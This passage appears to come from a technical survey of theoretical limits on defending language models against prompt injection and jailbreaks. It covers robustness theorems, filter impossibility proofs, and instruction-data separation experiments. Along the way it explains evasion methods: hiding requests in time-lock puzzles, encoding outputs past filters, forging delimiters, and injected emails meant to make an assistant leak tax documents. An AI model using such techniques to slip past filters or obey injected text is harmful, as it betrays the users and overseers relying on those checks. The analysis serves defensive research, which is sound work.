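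Researchers tested a model with a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of the MNIST test images, the model was guaranteed to give the original image's correct label after any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The researchers altered 100 images within that limit and asked people what digits they saw. The model agreed with them on 63% of these images, and on only 12% of another 50 that one of the researchers altered by hand. The guarantee was correct, but it covered some changes that should have changed the label. Including small rotations and shifts in the training helped somewhat, though models trained against large pixel changes still did worse on these images than an undefended model.

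*Balanced Adversarial Training* (Chen, Ji and Evans, 2022) reports the same problem in text models that judge whether one sentence follows from another or whether two sentences are paraphrases. Training a model to ignore harmless rewording can make it more likely to miss a real change of meaning. The paper introduces a training method that covers both kinds of change, so at least part of the problem comes from what developers choose to train on.

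An assistant trained to ignore injections may also drop legitimate content because it sounds like an order. For example, a summary of an inbox should include "Please tell everyone that the meeting has moved to Thursday", even though it is an instruction. A developer who labels too much text as injection will train the assistant to omit things the user needs. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) found that in tasks such as translation and editing, the two most secure models tested ignored instruction-like text in more than a quarter of cases. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) similarly found that defended models refused harmless requests because of where they appeared or which words they contained. However, in *TRACER* (2026), models trained against injection could still accurately use valid evidence from a document that also contained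 an injection.

### How much extra data

Even if an accurate and robust rule exists, learning it may take more examples than learning one that is only accurate. *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) proves this for two classes centred on opposite points in a space of k dimensions. The coordinates of each centre are around 1 in size, and every example adds noise of up to about k^(1/4) to each coordinate. With k = 10,000 that is about 10, ignoring constants, so a single coordinate carries very little information about the class. Yet one labelled example is enough for 99% accuracy. The classifier multiplies each coordinate of that example by the matching coordinate of a new input and adds up the results. The signal adds up to about k over all the coordinates, while the noise largely cancels out.

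An attacker can prevent the cancelling by shifting every coordinate by ε in whichever direction pushes the total toward the wrong answer. This changes the total by ε times the combined size of the weights. Weights learned from one noisy example are mostly noise, so the change is about εk^(5/4), which can easily exceed the signal. Averaging n examples divides the noise in the weights by √n, so the signal exceeds the attacker's change once n reaches about ε²√k. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can do much better. With fewer examples than this, apart from a logarithmic factor, the expected error under attack is about 50%, as bad as guessing.

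The gap disappears in a second task, where every feature is either +1 or −1. A model can round each feature to the nearer of the two values before using it, which cancels any change smaller than 1, and a single example is enough again. Linear classifiers can't round this way and still need many more. On MNIST, whose pixels are nearly all black or white, adding a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of images needed for robustness. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10. Schmidt and colleagues' network was right on 47% of attacked test images there, about 50 points below its score on attacked training images. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) also stresses how much the amount of training data matters for robust image classifiers.

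A role tag is discrete, like the features in the second task. But a language model turns tokens into lists of numbers and mixes each with its neighbours, so the signal that later layers use to identify who wrote the text is continuous, and an attacker's style can shift it. By analogy, a model should need fewer attack examples if it keeps the role signal distinct despite changes in style. Ordinary words are also discrete, but that doesn't help in the same way, because the attacker can choose different ones.

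Bubeck and colleagues' finding that relatively few examples are enough rests on a counting argument. Suppose one of N candidate rules is perfectly robust. A rule that fails on more than a share δ of inputs under attack will probably fail on at least one of a moderate number of examples, so testing all N candidates on roughly (ln N)/δ examples should leave only good ones. A rule that takes 1,000 bits to write down is one of 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates, and with δ = 1% this comes to about 70,000 examples. A shortage of data is therefore unlikely to prevent a model from learning a rule as short as "take no orders from passages tagged as data", provided the model can represent it compactly, but testing all 2¹⁰⁰⁰ candidates is infeasible.

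### Rules that are hard to find

Bubeck and colleagues' artificial task makes that search as hard as possible. A simple linear rule separates the two classes, but small changes to the input make it fail. The robust rule depends on a few randomly chosen hidden directions along which the classes are far apart. The data resemble ordinary noise so closely along those directions that an algorithm working from averages would need exponentially many averages to detect the difference.

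*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2018) shows that, for a related task, learning the robust rule is computationally hard even for methods that don't work from averages. This result relies on a standard cryptographic assumption, and it holds even though the rule tolerates changes comparable in size to the inputs.

In both tasks the robust rule is hidden from the learner, like a secret key. The developer of an email assistant, by contrast, already knows the rule for a summary request and can generate as many labelled examples as they like. The proofs give no reason to think a model would struggle to learn to read a tag. They are more relevant to the accountant's case, where a reliable way to recognise genuine requests might exist and still be impractical to learn, though nobody has shown that it is.

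### Training against a whole set of messages

Most of these results assume that the attacker makes small changes. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, drop this assumption and let the attacker replace an input x with anything in a set U(x). For the email assistant, U(x) could contain every inbox in which the tenth email has been replaced by some other text of up to a thousand tokens. The quantity to reduce is

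$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{z\in U(x)} \mathbf{1}\{h(z)\neq y\}\Big],$$

the share of inboxes for which at least one such email makes the rule h do the wrong thing.

The VC dimension of a collection of rules measures its flexibility. It is the largest number of inputs that the rules can label in every possible combination. If this number is finite, picking the rule that best fits the examples works for ordinary learning. Montasser and colleagues show that the equivalent method can fail for robust learning even when the VC dimension is 1. In the basic version of their construction, each rule is wrong on its own set of inputs, which an attacker can reach by altering ordinary ones, and no two rules share any of these inputs. A learner can tell from the training examples which rules fail near those examples, but not which fail elsewhere. If it must choose a single rule from the collection,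 it can therefore end up with a bad one, however much data it has, even though the collection contains a perfect one.

A learner that is allowed to combine rules avoids this problem. In this construction, a majority vote of any three rules is correct on every input, because at most one of the three is wrong on any given input. Montasser and colleagues prove that some learner of this kind succeeds for every collection with a finite VC dimension and every U, though it could need exponentially many examples.

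*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) reduced the number of training examples required to one proportional to the VC dimension, which is what ordinary learning needs in the worst case. The method trains many models on random resamples of the data, each against the worst attack on every example, and combines their predictions by vote. In some cases the number of models has to grow exponentially with the VC dimension, and with fewer models even unlimited data may not be enough. Many natural collections of rules need far fewer models. The result on training examples doesn't contradict Schmidt and colleagues, whose task was unusual in needing only one example for ordinary learning.

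So if some rule resists every message in U, the amount of data doesn't have to be much of a barrier. But the theorem assumes that each training run accounts for the worst message in U for every example. Nobody can search 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ emails, so real adversarial training uses the worst message that an attack program finds. The vote also depends on the models failing on different messages. They might not, because models that rely on the same weak features, like those in Tsipras and colleagues' task, fall for the same attacks.

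The developer also has to choose the right U. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (2026) found that training against word swaps and similar small changes did not reliably protect models against inserted content. *TRACER* reports that one small model trained on injections in retrieved documents obeyed only 6.1% of injections in that format, but its protection was uneven across formats.

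### Abstaining on unfamiliar messages

A developer may be unable to specify U. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) considers a learner that trains on ordinary inputs and is then tested on inputs of any kind. If the learner must answer every input, no guarantee is possible, because an attacker who finds one input it gets wrong can submit that input repeatedly. The learner is therefore allowed to abstain, and it chooses where to abstain after seeing the whole batch of test inputs without labels.

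The learner first trains a classifier h in the usual way, then looks for another rule that agrees with h on the training inputs but often disagrees with it on the test batch. The training data can't show which of the two is right, so the learner abstains wherever they differ and repeats the search until it finds no more such rules. The method allows for an attacker who knows h and chooses the batch accordingly, because the learner decides where to abstain only after the batch arrives.

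With n training examples, n test inputs and VC dimension v, the share of ordinary inputs the learner rejects plus the share of test inputs it gets wrong is about √(v/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. Ordinary learning achieves about v/n. If v is 100 and n is a million, these are 1% and 0.01%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that this increase is unavoidable.

For an email assistant, abstaining could mean holding a message until the user has looked at it. In theory, training an assistant to do this could protect it against kinds of injection its developer never imagined. No theorem guarantees this protection for an assistant that must act on every message. But the guarantee only limits the error rate across a batch, and an error rate of 1% over 10,000 emails allows 100 successful injections, when an attacker may need only one. An attacker can also cause many abstentions, because the guarantee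 limits them only on ordinary inputs. Finally, an assistant usually has to act on each email as it arrives, without waiting for thousands more, although Montasser lists later work that extends the theory to inputs arriving in sequence.

The theory also assumes that each input has one correct answer, and that this answer is the same in training and in use. As with injection invariance, this assumption holds for the summary task but can fail for requests from the accountant.

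## Impossibility proofs about retained behaviours and filters

The theorems about classifiers don't account for how the text a language model has read so far affects what it does next. Since 2023 several groups have proved limits for language models specifically. One result suggests that training only makes bad behaviour rare, and that a long enough text can bring it back. Most of the others concern wrappers, the filters and rewriting steps that a developer puts around a model without changing it. Those limits matter to a company that relies on a filter, but they do not imply that training must fail.

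### Bringing back a rare behaviour

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, treat a model as a blend of two sources of text, P₋, which behaves badly, and P₊, which behaves well:

$$P = \alpha P_- + (1-\alpha)P_+ .$$

The number α is the bad source's share before the model has read anything, and training makes it small. As the model reads a prompt s, the shares change according to Bayes' rule:

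$$\frac{\text{share of } P_-}{\text{share of } P_+} = \frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}\cdot\frac{P_-(s)}{P_+(s)} .$$

An attacker therefore wants text that the bad source is much more likely to produce than the good one. Wolf and colleagues measure how strongly each sentence favours the bad source in nats, where one nat multiplies the odds that the text came from that source by e, about 2.72. Their main assumption is that each further sentence drawn from the bad source adds more than β nats on average, no matter how many came before it.

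Suppose α is one in a million and β is 0.5. To reach even odds, the attacker has to multiply the odds by a million, which takes ln(10⁶) ≈ 13.8 nats, or about 28 sentences. After 40 sentences the odds are nearly 500 to 1 in favour of the bad source. If better training made α another million times smaller, the attacker would need only 28 more sentences.

The theorem guarantees that some prompt works at a length of

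$$\frac{1}{\beta}\left(\ln\frac{1}{\alpha}+\ln\frac{1}{\varepsilon}+\ln 4\right)$$

sentences. Behaviour here has a score from −1 to +1, the bad source's average score stays below some negative ceiling after every prompt, and ε is how far above that ceiling the model's own average may remain. With ε = 0.1 the example needs 35 sentences. If the developer generates n answers and keeps the best-behaved one, the attacker needs a further (ln n)/β sentences, which is 14 for a thousand answers.

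On Meta's Llama models, the researchers estimated ln(1/α) at 18 to 30 and β at 5 to 20, which would put even odds of misbehaviour at between one and six sentences. For one behaviour in the chat version of Llama 2, the fitted value was three sentences, and the model did start to misbehave at about that length. Nobody can extract the two sources from a real model, so the researchers used a copy they had trained to behave badly as a stand-in for P₋.

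### When trusted instructions come first

In an injection attack, the model reads the developer's instructions before it reaches the injected text. Wolf and colleagues cover a similar case, in which a well-behaved text of fixed length precedes the attacker's. The earlier text helps, but the extra text that the attacker needs grows only in proportion to its length. They estimate that ten sentences of instructions would require 20 to 30 more sentences from the attacker, plus a margin for chance. In their experiment, a standard opening prompt delayed the misbehaviour by about one sentence. If this applied to injection, any sufficiently long document could override the developer's instructions.

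However, the calculation treats the developer's words and the attacker's words alike, as evidence about which source is writing. A role tag can change that. A translator who reads a hundred threatening letters learns about their writers but has no reason to start making threats. Similarly, a model that uses the tag properly would treat a hostile email as evidence about its sender, not about how the assistant behaves. Both sources would then give the email the same probability, so the ratio P₋(s)/P₊(s) would equal 1 and no amount of email would shift the odds.

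Current models seem to fall short of this, since *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* found that style outweighs the tag when the two conflict.

### Whether the mixture describes a trained model

Wolf and colleagues argue that any language model is a mixture of a good and a bad component, because its training data came from many sources that can be sorted into a good group and a bad group. This is correct, but the theorem also requires that the bad component behave badly after every possible prompt and that the two components stay distinguishable however long the text gets.

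An injection-invariant model cannot meet these conditions with the stranger's text as the evidence, because the theorem would then imply that the model's output depends on that text, and by definition it doesn't. So the theorem can't show that injection invariance is impossible. It shows that training fails if it makes obedience to injected instructions rare but the data can still bring it back. The paper's abstract likewise refers to training that weakens a behaviour without removing it.

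The condition about lasting evidence matters too. Suppose the first sentence supplies 0.5 nats and each later one supplies 5% less than the one before. However long the text, the total never exceeds 10 nats, which multiplies the odds by about 22,000. Starting from one in a million, the bad source's share never rises above about 2%. That is still too high for an assistant with access to tax documents, but extra length would no longer guarantee success. (Wolf and colleagues do extend their result to evidence that fades more slowly than this.)

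Training may leave the behaviour in place. The estimate of β was five times smaller for the raw Llama model than for the chat version, which had been trained on human preferences. The team conjectures that such training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish, so that each hostile sentence has more effect.

Of the proofs in this section, this one applies most directly to a trained model, and it makes testable predictions. Longer injections should work better, and each tenfold reduction in α should add the same number of sentences to the shortest successful attack, about five if β is 0.5. If a training method kept the success rate flat as injections grew longer, that would be evidence that the mixture is the wrong description of the model.

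### Never exactly zero

A common argument for the claim that training can't remove a behaviour starts from the last step of a language model's computation. The network gives each token i in its vocabulary a score zᵢ, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}} .$$

A language model's softmax uses exponentials, which are always positive, so every token has a nonzero probability of coming next. Every finite output, including a command that forwards tax documents, therefore has a nonzero probability after every input.

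This is true of softmax models, but it implies little, because a positive probability can still be negligible. Suppose training ensured that, whatever strangers put in the inbox, the one token that can start a send command scores at least 30 below the best token. Its probability would be at most e⁻³⁰, or about one in ten trillion. A service that handled a billion emails a day would expect at most one accidental send command in roughly 30 years. Many systems also discard all but the most likely tokens before choosing one, which makes the other probabilities exactly zero. Wolf and colleagues point out that discarding tokens wouldn't protect a model whose bad source already dominated its output, but softmax does not imply that such a source exists.

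For texts up to any fixed length, one can always write a softmax model as a mixture in which a bad source has a positive share, α. If the model is injection-invariant, α must shrink as the permitted length grows, at least as fast as the evidence accumulates. The theorem, however, needs a single α that works for every length.

### The defence trilemma

Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues (2026), in *The Defense Trilemma*, consider a wrapper D that rewrites each prompt before the model reads it. A function f measures how badly the model behaves on a prompt x, and the prompt is safe if f(x) is below a threshold τ. A developer might want D to be continuous, so that similar prompts get similar rewrites; to preserve utility, by leaving every safe prompt unchanged; and to be complete, meaning that f(D(x)) is below τ for every x. The paper proves that no wrapper can have all three if the space of prompts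 is connected (in one piece) and contains both safe and unsafe prompts.

To illustrate the proof on a line, suppose the prompts are the numbers from 0 to 1, with f(x) = x and τ = 0.5. The wrapper must leave 0.49, 0.499, 0.4999 and so on unchanged. These numbers approach 0.5, so by continuity D(0.5) = 0.5. The score there is τ, not below it, so the wrapper is not complete.

The general argument has the same form. The set of prompts that a continuous wrapper leaves unchanged is closed, meaning it contains all its limit points. The safe region is open, and in a connected space only the empty set and the whole space are both open and closed. The safe region must therefore have a limit point z outside itself, where f(z) = τ, and the wrapper leaves z unchanged.

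This establishes only that one borderline prompt gets through. Bhatt and colleagues note that if the model's behaviour at the threshold is a polite refusal, the theorem still holds but the prompt does no harm. They also prove that a region of clearly unsafe prompts can get through, but only where f rises steeply compared with how quickly the wrapper can lower it. That region is empty when f can fall as steeply along the wrapper's path as it rises anywhere.

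The larger difficulty is that the space of texts is not connected, because strings of tokens are separate points with nothing between them. Every map on such a space is continuous, so any wrapper automatically has the first property, and the premise that the space is connected is false. Bhatt and colleagues include a counterexample with only two prompts, one safe and one unsafe, where a wrapper that turns both into the safe one has all three properties. The same approach works for all 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ possible emails of a thousand tokens if the wrapper leaves the safe ones alone and replaces each unsafe one with a harmless notice. Working out which emails are unsafe may be very hard, but for reasons unrelated to topology.

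The paper tries to apply the theorem to real text by using a standard result that any finite set of scores measured on real text extends to a continuous function on a connected space containing that text. The theorem then applies to the larger space, but the point z may lie between texts, in which case nobody can type it.

Bhatt and colleagues separately prove, for finite sets and without topology, that a complete wrapper that preserves utility must send two different inputs to the same output. If u is an unsafe input, its rewrite D(u) is safe, so the wrapper leaves D(u) unchanged and sends both u and D(u) to D(u). They describe this as a loss of information, but it is the desired result for injection, because merging the two inputs gives injection invariance if D removes the stranger's instructions from the inbox. Anyone who wants a record of attacks has to log the input before the wrapper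 changes it.

Their own data show how much the result depends on continuity. They scored prompts for GPT-3.5 Turbo on a grid and filled 82 cells, 66 of which were unsafe. A discontinuous wrapper that could move a prompt by up to eight cells left none of them unsafe, though it had access to every cell's score.

Bhatt and colleagues exempt training, changes to the model's architecture, hard blocklists, output filters and human review from their trilemma. It therefore constrains one kind of wrapper, not a trained model. The theorem on whether a model can keep instructions and data apart is a separate result about the model itself. Bhatt and colleagues also checked their roughly 360 theorems with the proof assistant Lean. This confirms that the conclusions follow from the premises, but Lean can't establish the premise that prompts form a connected space.

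### Filters that judge meaning

A filter that blocks text based on its meaning may have to work out what a program does, since text can contain code. Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, connect this task to Rice's theorem (1953). According to the theorem, no algorithm can decide for every program whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do.

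Suppose a program runs another computation and then deletes the user's files if that computation finishes. The program is harmful exactly when the computation finishes, so a filter that always classified such programs correctly could tell whether any computation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that, so no such filter can exist.

The theorem applies to both input and output filters, but it assumes programs with unlimited memory. Real prompts and computers are finite, so in principle a large enough table could list the right answer for every prompt. Glukhov and colleagues accept that the theorem "does not technically apply" in practice, but they cite the long struggle to detect computer viruses as evidence that the problem remains hard.

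Undecidability also rules out only a filter that blocks every harmful input and never blocks a harmless one. A mail filter that holds every message containing code lets no malicious program through, but it also delays some legitimate messages. An assistant that only summarises email does not need to predict what an attached program would do, because it has no reason to run it.

Glukhov and colleagues have a second result that covers text of limited length, but only for output filters. It assumes that the user can get the model to encode its answer with any reversible code, and that the user may know how to decode it. If some strings are forbidden, any allowed string could be an encoded version of one of them, so a filter that never lets forbidden content through would have to block everything.

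In an injection attack, it is the stranger who can decode the message. The assistant would first have to obey the stranger's instruction to encode the tax documents, which is what injection training tries to prevent. If that training fails, a filter that searches outgoing mail for tax data could miss the encoded copy. A rule against sending anything to unknown addresses would still work, because it doesn't depend on what the message means. Glukhov and colleagues recommend moving towards such checks on form and controls on access. They consider only mechanisms outside the model, which they distinguish from alignment, so neither result limits what training can do.

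### Filters that are weaker than the model

Developers like filters partly because they are small and fast. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, prove that this can be a fatal weakness. Their proof uses time-lock puzzles, which a person can create quickly but which take everyone else a set amount of time to solve. The classic version, from 1996, asks for

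$$r^{(2^t)} \bmod n,$$

where n is the product of two secret primes. Without the primes, the only known method is to square r repeatedly, t times in a row, and extra computers don't help. The puzzle's creator knows the primes and can take a shortcut.

The theorem shows that, for any sufficiently varied source of innocent prompts, there is a model and a way of hiding harmful requests in innocent-looking prompts such that no filter much faster than the model can tell these prompts from innocent ones. Each request is hidden in a time-lock puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. The proof assumes that such puzzles exist, as most cryptographers believe.

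The result is an existence proof, based on a model that Ball and colleagues built for the purpose. The model checks each prompt for a hidden puzzle, solves it and answers the request inside. They concede that this behaviour may be contrived, but argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography have led to real losses, such as the theft of over $60 million from a program on the Ethereum network in 2016. The published version, *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026), adds that an outside body with no access to a model's internals needs a filter that works for every possible model. That argument is fair for a regulator but weaker for a developer designing a filter for a model they trained themselves.

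The 2025 version also has variants that defeat every polynomial-time filter, even one more powerful than the model. Polynomial time is the usual theoretical standard for an efficient algorithm. In these variants, the attacker uses a key that belongs to the model, so somebody must have rigged the model in advance.

Output filters can also fail, even when they have more computing power than the model. Ball and colleagues consider harm that is difficult to recognise, such as a business plan that subtly excludes certain customers, and note that output filtering is trivial when harm is easy to recognise. If a model asked for a summary responds with a command to send mail, that is easy to recognise. Their theorem on filters that rewrite prompts is also limited to edits that leave the hidden message recoverable.

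*Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (*Quanta Magazine*, 2025) reports that Greg Gluch and his colleagues began by asking whether anyone can align language models from outside without understanding how they work inside. Gluch considers the answer a resounding no. The theorem is narrower than the article's title, because it concerns filters with much less computing power than the model. The researchers conclude that judgement has to be part of the model, which is an argument for training.

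Training does not automatically supply that judgement. Ball and colleagues describe a follow-up attack based on the same idea that got harmful answers from several commercial models despite their safety training. That attack was a jailbreak, however, and a model that uncovers an instruction hidden in an email can also ignore it because it is in the data. These theorems don't settle how well existing detectors withstand attacks, which has to be tested by experiment.

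### An argument from Gödel's theorem

The broadest claim comes from Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2025) uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to argue that any set of guardrails will fail to stop some adversarial prompts. The paper counts alignment training as a guardrail, so the claim covers trained models as well as wrappers. When NIST announced the published version in June 2026, it quoted Vassilev as saying "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust". NIST advises organisations to keep searching for new attacks, update their guardrails and limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

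The theorem concerns a checker, a program that accepts a statement if given a valid proof of it. Vassilev shows that for any checker there is a true statement it can never verify. The statement has the form "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits", where x is a prompt that the policy blocks. If the policy blocks infinitely many prompts, many such statements are true, because only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer.

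A search program could go through the blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of this statement for some x, and then output x. Its length would be a fixed amount plus the few bits needed to write n, which is 20 bits when n is a million. For large enough n, the program is shorter than n bits, yet it would output an x that, according to the accepted proof, no program that short can output. So if the checker accepts only true statements, the search can never succeed. This argument is sound, and Gregory Chaitin published a version of it in 1974.

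But the statement that the checker can't verify is about the length of computer programs, not about whether x is adversarial, and x comes from the set of prompts that the policy already blocks. The paper's conclusion that every policy lets some adversarial prompt through therefore does not follow. A guardrail that blocks every message is a counterexample, since it can't verify statements about program length either, yet nothing gets past it. Such a guardrail is useless, but the proof doesn't require a policy to be useful.

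Vassilev gives a second version for real models, which can read only a limited amount of text at once. Its proof allows for the case where every blocked prompt has a short program, which makes the statement false for all of them. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem because the checker doesn't verify the statement, but this isn't a limitation, since a checker shouldn't verify a false statement.

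This case also normally applies to a large guardrail. The search program has to contain the checker, so n must be larger than the checker. A safety classifier with 8 billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 128 billion bits. A prompt of a million tokens is about four million characters, or 32 million bits, and a program that prints it is barely longer. No prompt that fits in the model's context window could then make the statement true, so the proof places no limit on that guardrail, whether it is a separate filter or the trained model itself.

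## Whether a model can keep instructions and data apart

Prompt injection would stop working if a model carried out instructions only from the developer and the user, and treated all other text as data. In June 2026 three independent researchers published an argument that no ordinary language model can do this perfectly, but the last step of their proof doesn't follow from the rest. Experiments with modified models still point to a practical difficulty, because a model can register exactly which words came from an outsider and still obey them.

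### Measuring separation

Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?*, proposed a formal measure of the problem. They treat a model g as a function with two inputs, one for instructions and one for data. They then take a probe x, a short instruction unrelated to the task, and compare the model's behaviour when x is in the data with its behaviour when x is in the instructions. The separation score is

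$$\mathrm{sep}(g)=\mathbb{E}_{(s,d,x)}\; D\big(g(s,\,x+d),\; g(s+x,\,d)\big),$$

where s is the task, d is the data, + joins two texts, and D measures how much two probability distributions over outputs differ. A model that simply ran its two inputs together would score zero.

Nobody can compute D over all possible outputs, so the team instead checks whether a telltale word appears in the model's answer. In one test item, the model has to judge the sentiment of a passage about a failed product launch, and the probe asks for the word for a group of crows. If "murder" appears in the answer, the model has almost certainly obeyed the probe. The practical score is the share of items where the word does not appear when the probe is in the data, counting only items where it does appear when the probe is in the instructions. The team's dataset, SEP, has 9,160 items.

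Without special measures, the models of 2024 scored between 13% and 73%. GPT-4 scored 21%, and a carefully chosen prompt raised this to 95%, though GPT-4 had also helped to write the dataset. Fine-tuning raised the average score of seven open models from 37.5% to 95.5%, but it also lowered their utility. Utility here means how often a model answered the probe when it was in the instructions. Average utility fell from 68% to 50%, and Llama 2 7B's fell from 83% to 17%. The fine-tuned models had partly learned to ignore probes wherever they appeared.

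Zverev and colleagues suspected that a real solution would need a new architecture, but added that experiments can't prove that existing techniques could never provide one. The loss of utility has since turned out to be avoidable. Penman (2026) reached 98.8% separation on SEP in *Semantic Overlays*, with a utility of 93%, about the same as the untreated model's.

A high separation score does not imply injection invariance. The score compares a probe in the data with the same probe in the instructions, whereas invariance compares data that contain an injection with data that do not. A model that obeyed every injected instruction but always responded to them in French would score well on the formal measure. The probes are also harmless, unoptimised questions. *SecOPD* runs each SEP item with six fixed forms of attack, some of which imitate the markers that separate parts of the input, but these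 attacks don't adapt to the model either.

### The inseparability theorem

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, consider only a model's control decisions, such as whether to refuse a request, call a tool or write to memory. They define a property called semantic-faithful control. If two untrusted texts u and u′ mean the same thing, the model should make the same control decisions after reading either one. With s for the trusted instructions and C for the probabilities of the possible decisions, this is

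$$u \equiv u' \;\Longrightarrow\; C(s,u)=C(s,u').$$

An assistant that forwards the tax documents whenever an email asks for them, in any wording, has this property but is completely insecure. An assistant that never lets an email affect its decisions also has the property. The theorem matters for injection because a proof that no model can have the property would rule out this secure assistant too.

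The argument begins with embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model substitutes for tokens. The word "send" has the same embedding in the developer's instructions and in a stranger's email. Suppose somebody sees only a representation taken from inside the model, which is equally likely to come from trusted or untrusted text, and has to guess which. Even the best possible guesser is wrong with probability

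$$\tfrac{1}{2}\,(1-\mathrm{TV}),$$

where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of representations. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The guess can therefore be perfect only if there is no overlap.

Untrusted text also reaches the control decisions. To choose its next token, a model forms weighted sums of information from all earlier positions, a step known as attention. The email occupies some of those positions, and the model has to give them some weight to summarise it.

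The remaining premise is that training is finite. A stranger can phrase or encode one request in unlimited ways, and the developer can train on only some of them. Correct behaviour on those does not guarantee correct behaviour on the others. Pant and colleagues conclude that no mechanism inside such a model can guarantee semantic-faithful control, so preventing prompt injection perfectly requires some enforced separation.

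They also measured public collections of system prompts and user messages, and found that between 62% and 82% of the distinct tokens in the prompts also occurred in the messages. When tokens were weighted by frequency, the prompt and message distributions overlapped by 52% to 55%. By the formula above, a guess based on a single token then has an error of 26% or 27%.

Pant and colleagues used a different measure, maximum mean discrepancy, for the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B. The difference between instructions and user messages grew from 0.61 at the embeddings to 0.91 at layer 8, then fell to 0.76 at layer 31. The team interprets this as substantial overlap at every layer. However, the measure can be small for two groups of points that lie close together without overlapping, so it doesn't establish overlap.

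They also tried five well-known attack designs on Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, and both models refused all five. The injected text did change the length and framing of some replies, which they take as a sign that the text reached the computations behind the decision to refuse. They concede that these changes do not violate semantic-faithful control, because both models still refused.

### The gap in the proof

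The premise that training is finite supports the claim that good behaviour in training doesn't guarantee good behaviour elsewhere. In the last step of the proof, Pant and colleagues conclude that the property actually fails for some pair of texts, which doesn't follow. A child who has done a hundred sums correctly isn't guaranteed to get the next one right, but may still know how to add.

A model whose control decision never changes is a simple counterexample. If an assistant can summarise email but always decides against using a tool, a stranger can't change that decision by rewording an email. One could object that no information from the email reaches the decision in such a model, so the model doesn't satisfy the premise about attention.

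A slightly more elaborate model avoids this objection. Suppose the assistant's only available action is to mail its finished summary to the user, and the developer's text always begins with the token "yes" or "no", which sets whether it does so. An early layer assigns each position a 1 if it is the first in the sequence and holds "yes", and a 0 otherwise. A later layer averages these numbers over all positions, including those in the emails, and the assistant sends the summary only if the average is above zero.

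Every position in an email contributes a zero, whatever the stranger writes there, so the decision depends only on the developer's setting. This holds even though the model attends to the emails and uses the same embeddings for trusted and untrusted words. The rest of the network can still read and summarise the emails. Ordinary training could in principle produce these weights.

Pant and colleagues state two further assumptions that exclude such weights, which they call pathological, but they say the main theorem doesn't need these assumptions. They also argue that a model without the assumed properties would be unresponsive to its user. That isn't true of the model in the example, whose summaries still depend on what the emails contain.

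A weaker version of the theorem is sound, but it restates a known limit on certifying a model by testing it on examples. Anyone could verify the small model above by inspecting its weights, but doing so for a network with billions of weights would be far harder.

The premise about provenance is also only partly proved. Pant and colleagues prove overlap between trusted and untrusted text for single tokens, but they assume it for the hidden states that matter to control decisions. A single "the" could have come from anyone, but a model doesn't have to judge each word in isolation. If every untrusted passage follows a role tag that an outsider cannot write or remove, no untrusted sequence is identical to a trusted one, tags included. The total variation distance between the tagged sequences is then 1 and the error is zero, however well the outsider imitates the developer.

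### Marks that an outsider cannot write

Pant and colleagues answer that an attacker can include the tags in an email, since they are tokens like any others. This is true of delimiters typed in ordinary characters, such as a row of dashes or a pair of XML tags. An attacker can type the same characters to make it look as if the data have ended and a new instruction has begun.

An attacker can't forge a reserved token, such as a role tag, if the surrounding software handles it properly, but the model still has to learn what the token means. Penman points out that these tokens usually mark only where a turn begins and ends, so the model also has to keep track of where it is in the conversation.

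Penman trained three versions of the same model on the same data, one with reserved tokens, one with textual delimiters and one with no marker. All three had separation scores between 97% and 98% on SEP. On AlpacaFarm, another standard set of injections, the version with no marker obeyed 14% of the attacks and the other two obeyed none. None of the attacks forged the delimiters of the model being tested, so the experiment didn't measure the main advantage of reserved tokens.

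Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, put the mark on every token in the data instead of at the boundaries. Their method leaves the embeddings of instructions alone. For data, it splits each embedding into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by 90 degrees:

$$(a,\,b)\;\longmapsto\;(-b,\,a).$$

The rotated embedding has the same length as the original and is perpendicular to it. The word "send" in an email therefore has a different representation from "send" in the developer's instructions, and nothing written in the email can undo this. The method adds no parameters. The team then trained each model on about 52,000 ordinary examples of tasks and answers, none of which contained attacks.

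ASIDE raised SEP scores by 12 to 44 percentage points compared with models that had the same training plus special tokens and a warning in the prompt. Utility usually changed little. Average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on a set of injections in ordinary text, and from 45.6% to 28.1% on one of two sets derived from StruQ, an earlier training defence. The improvement was uneven, and Llama 2 7B did slightly worse with ASIDE on the other StruQ set.

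In Llama 3.1 8B with ASIDE, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activations could tell instruction tokens from data tokens with 100% accuracy from the first layer. The model contained this information but had not learned to act on it. It followed 41% of the injections in the first StruQ set, compared with 43% for the ordinary version, so confusion about the source of the text is unlikely to be the main reason for these failures.

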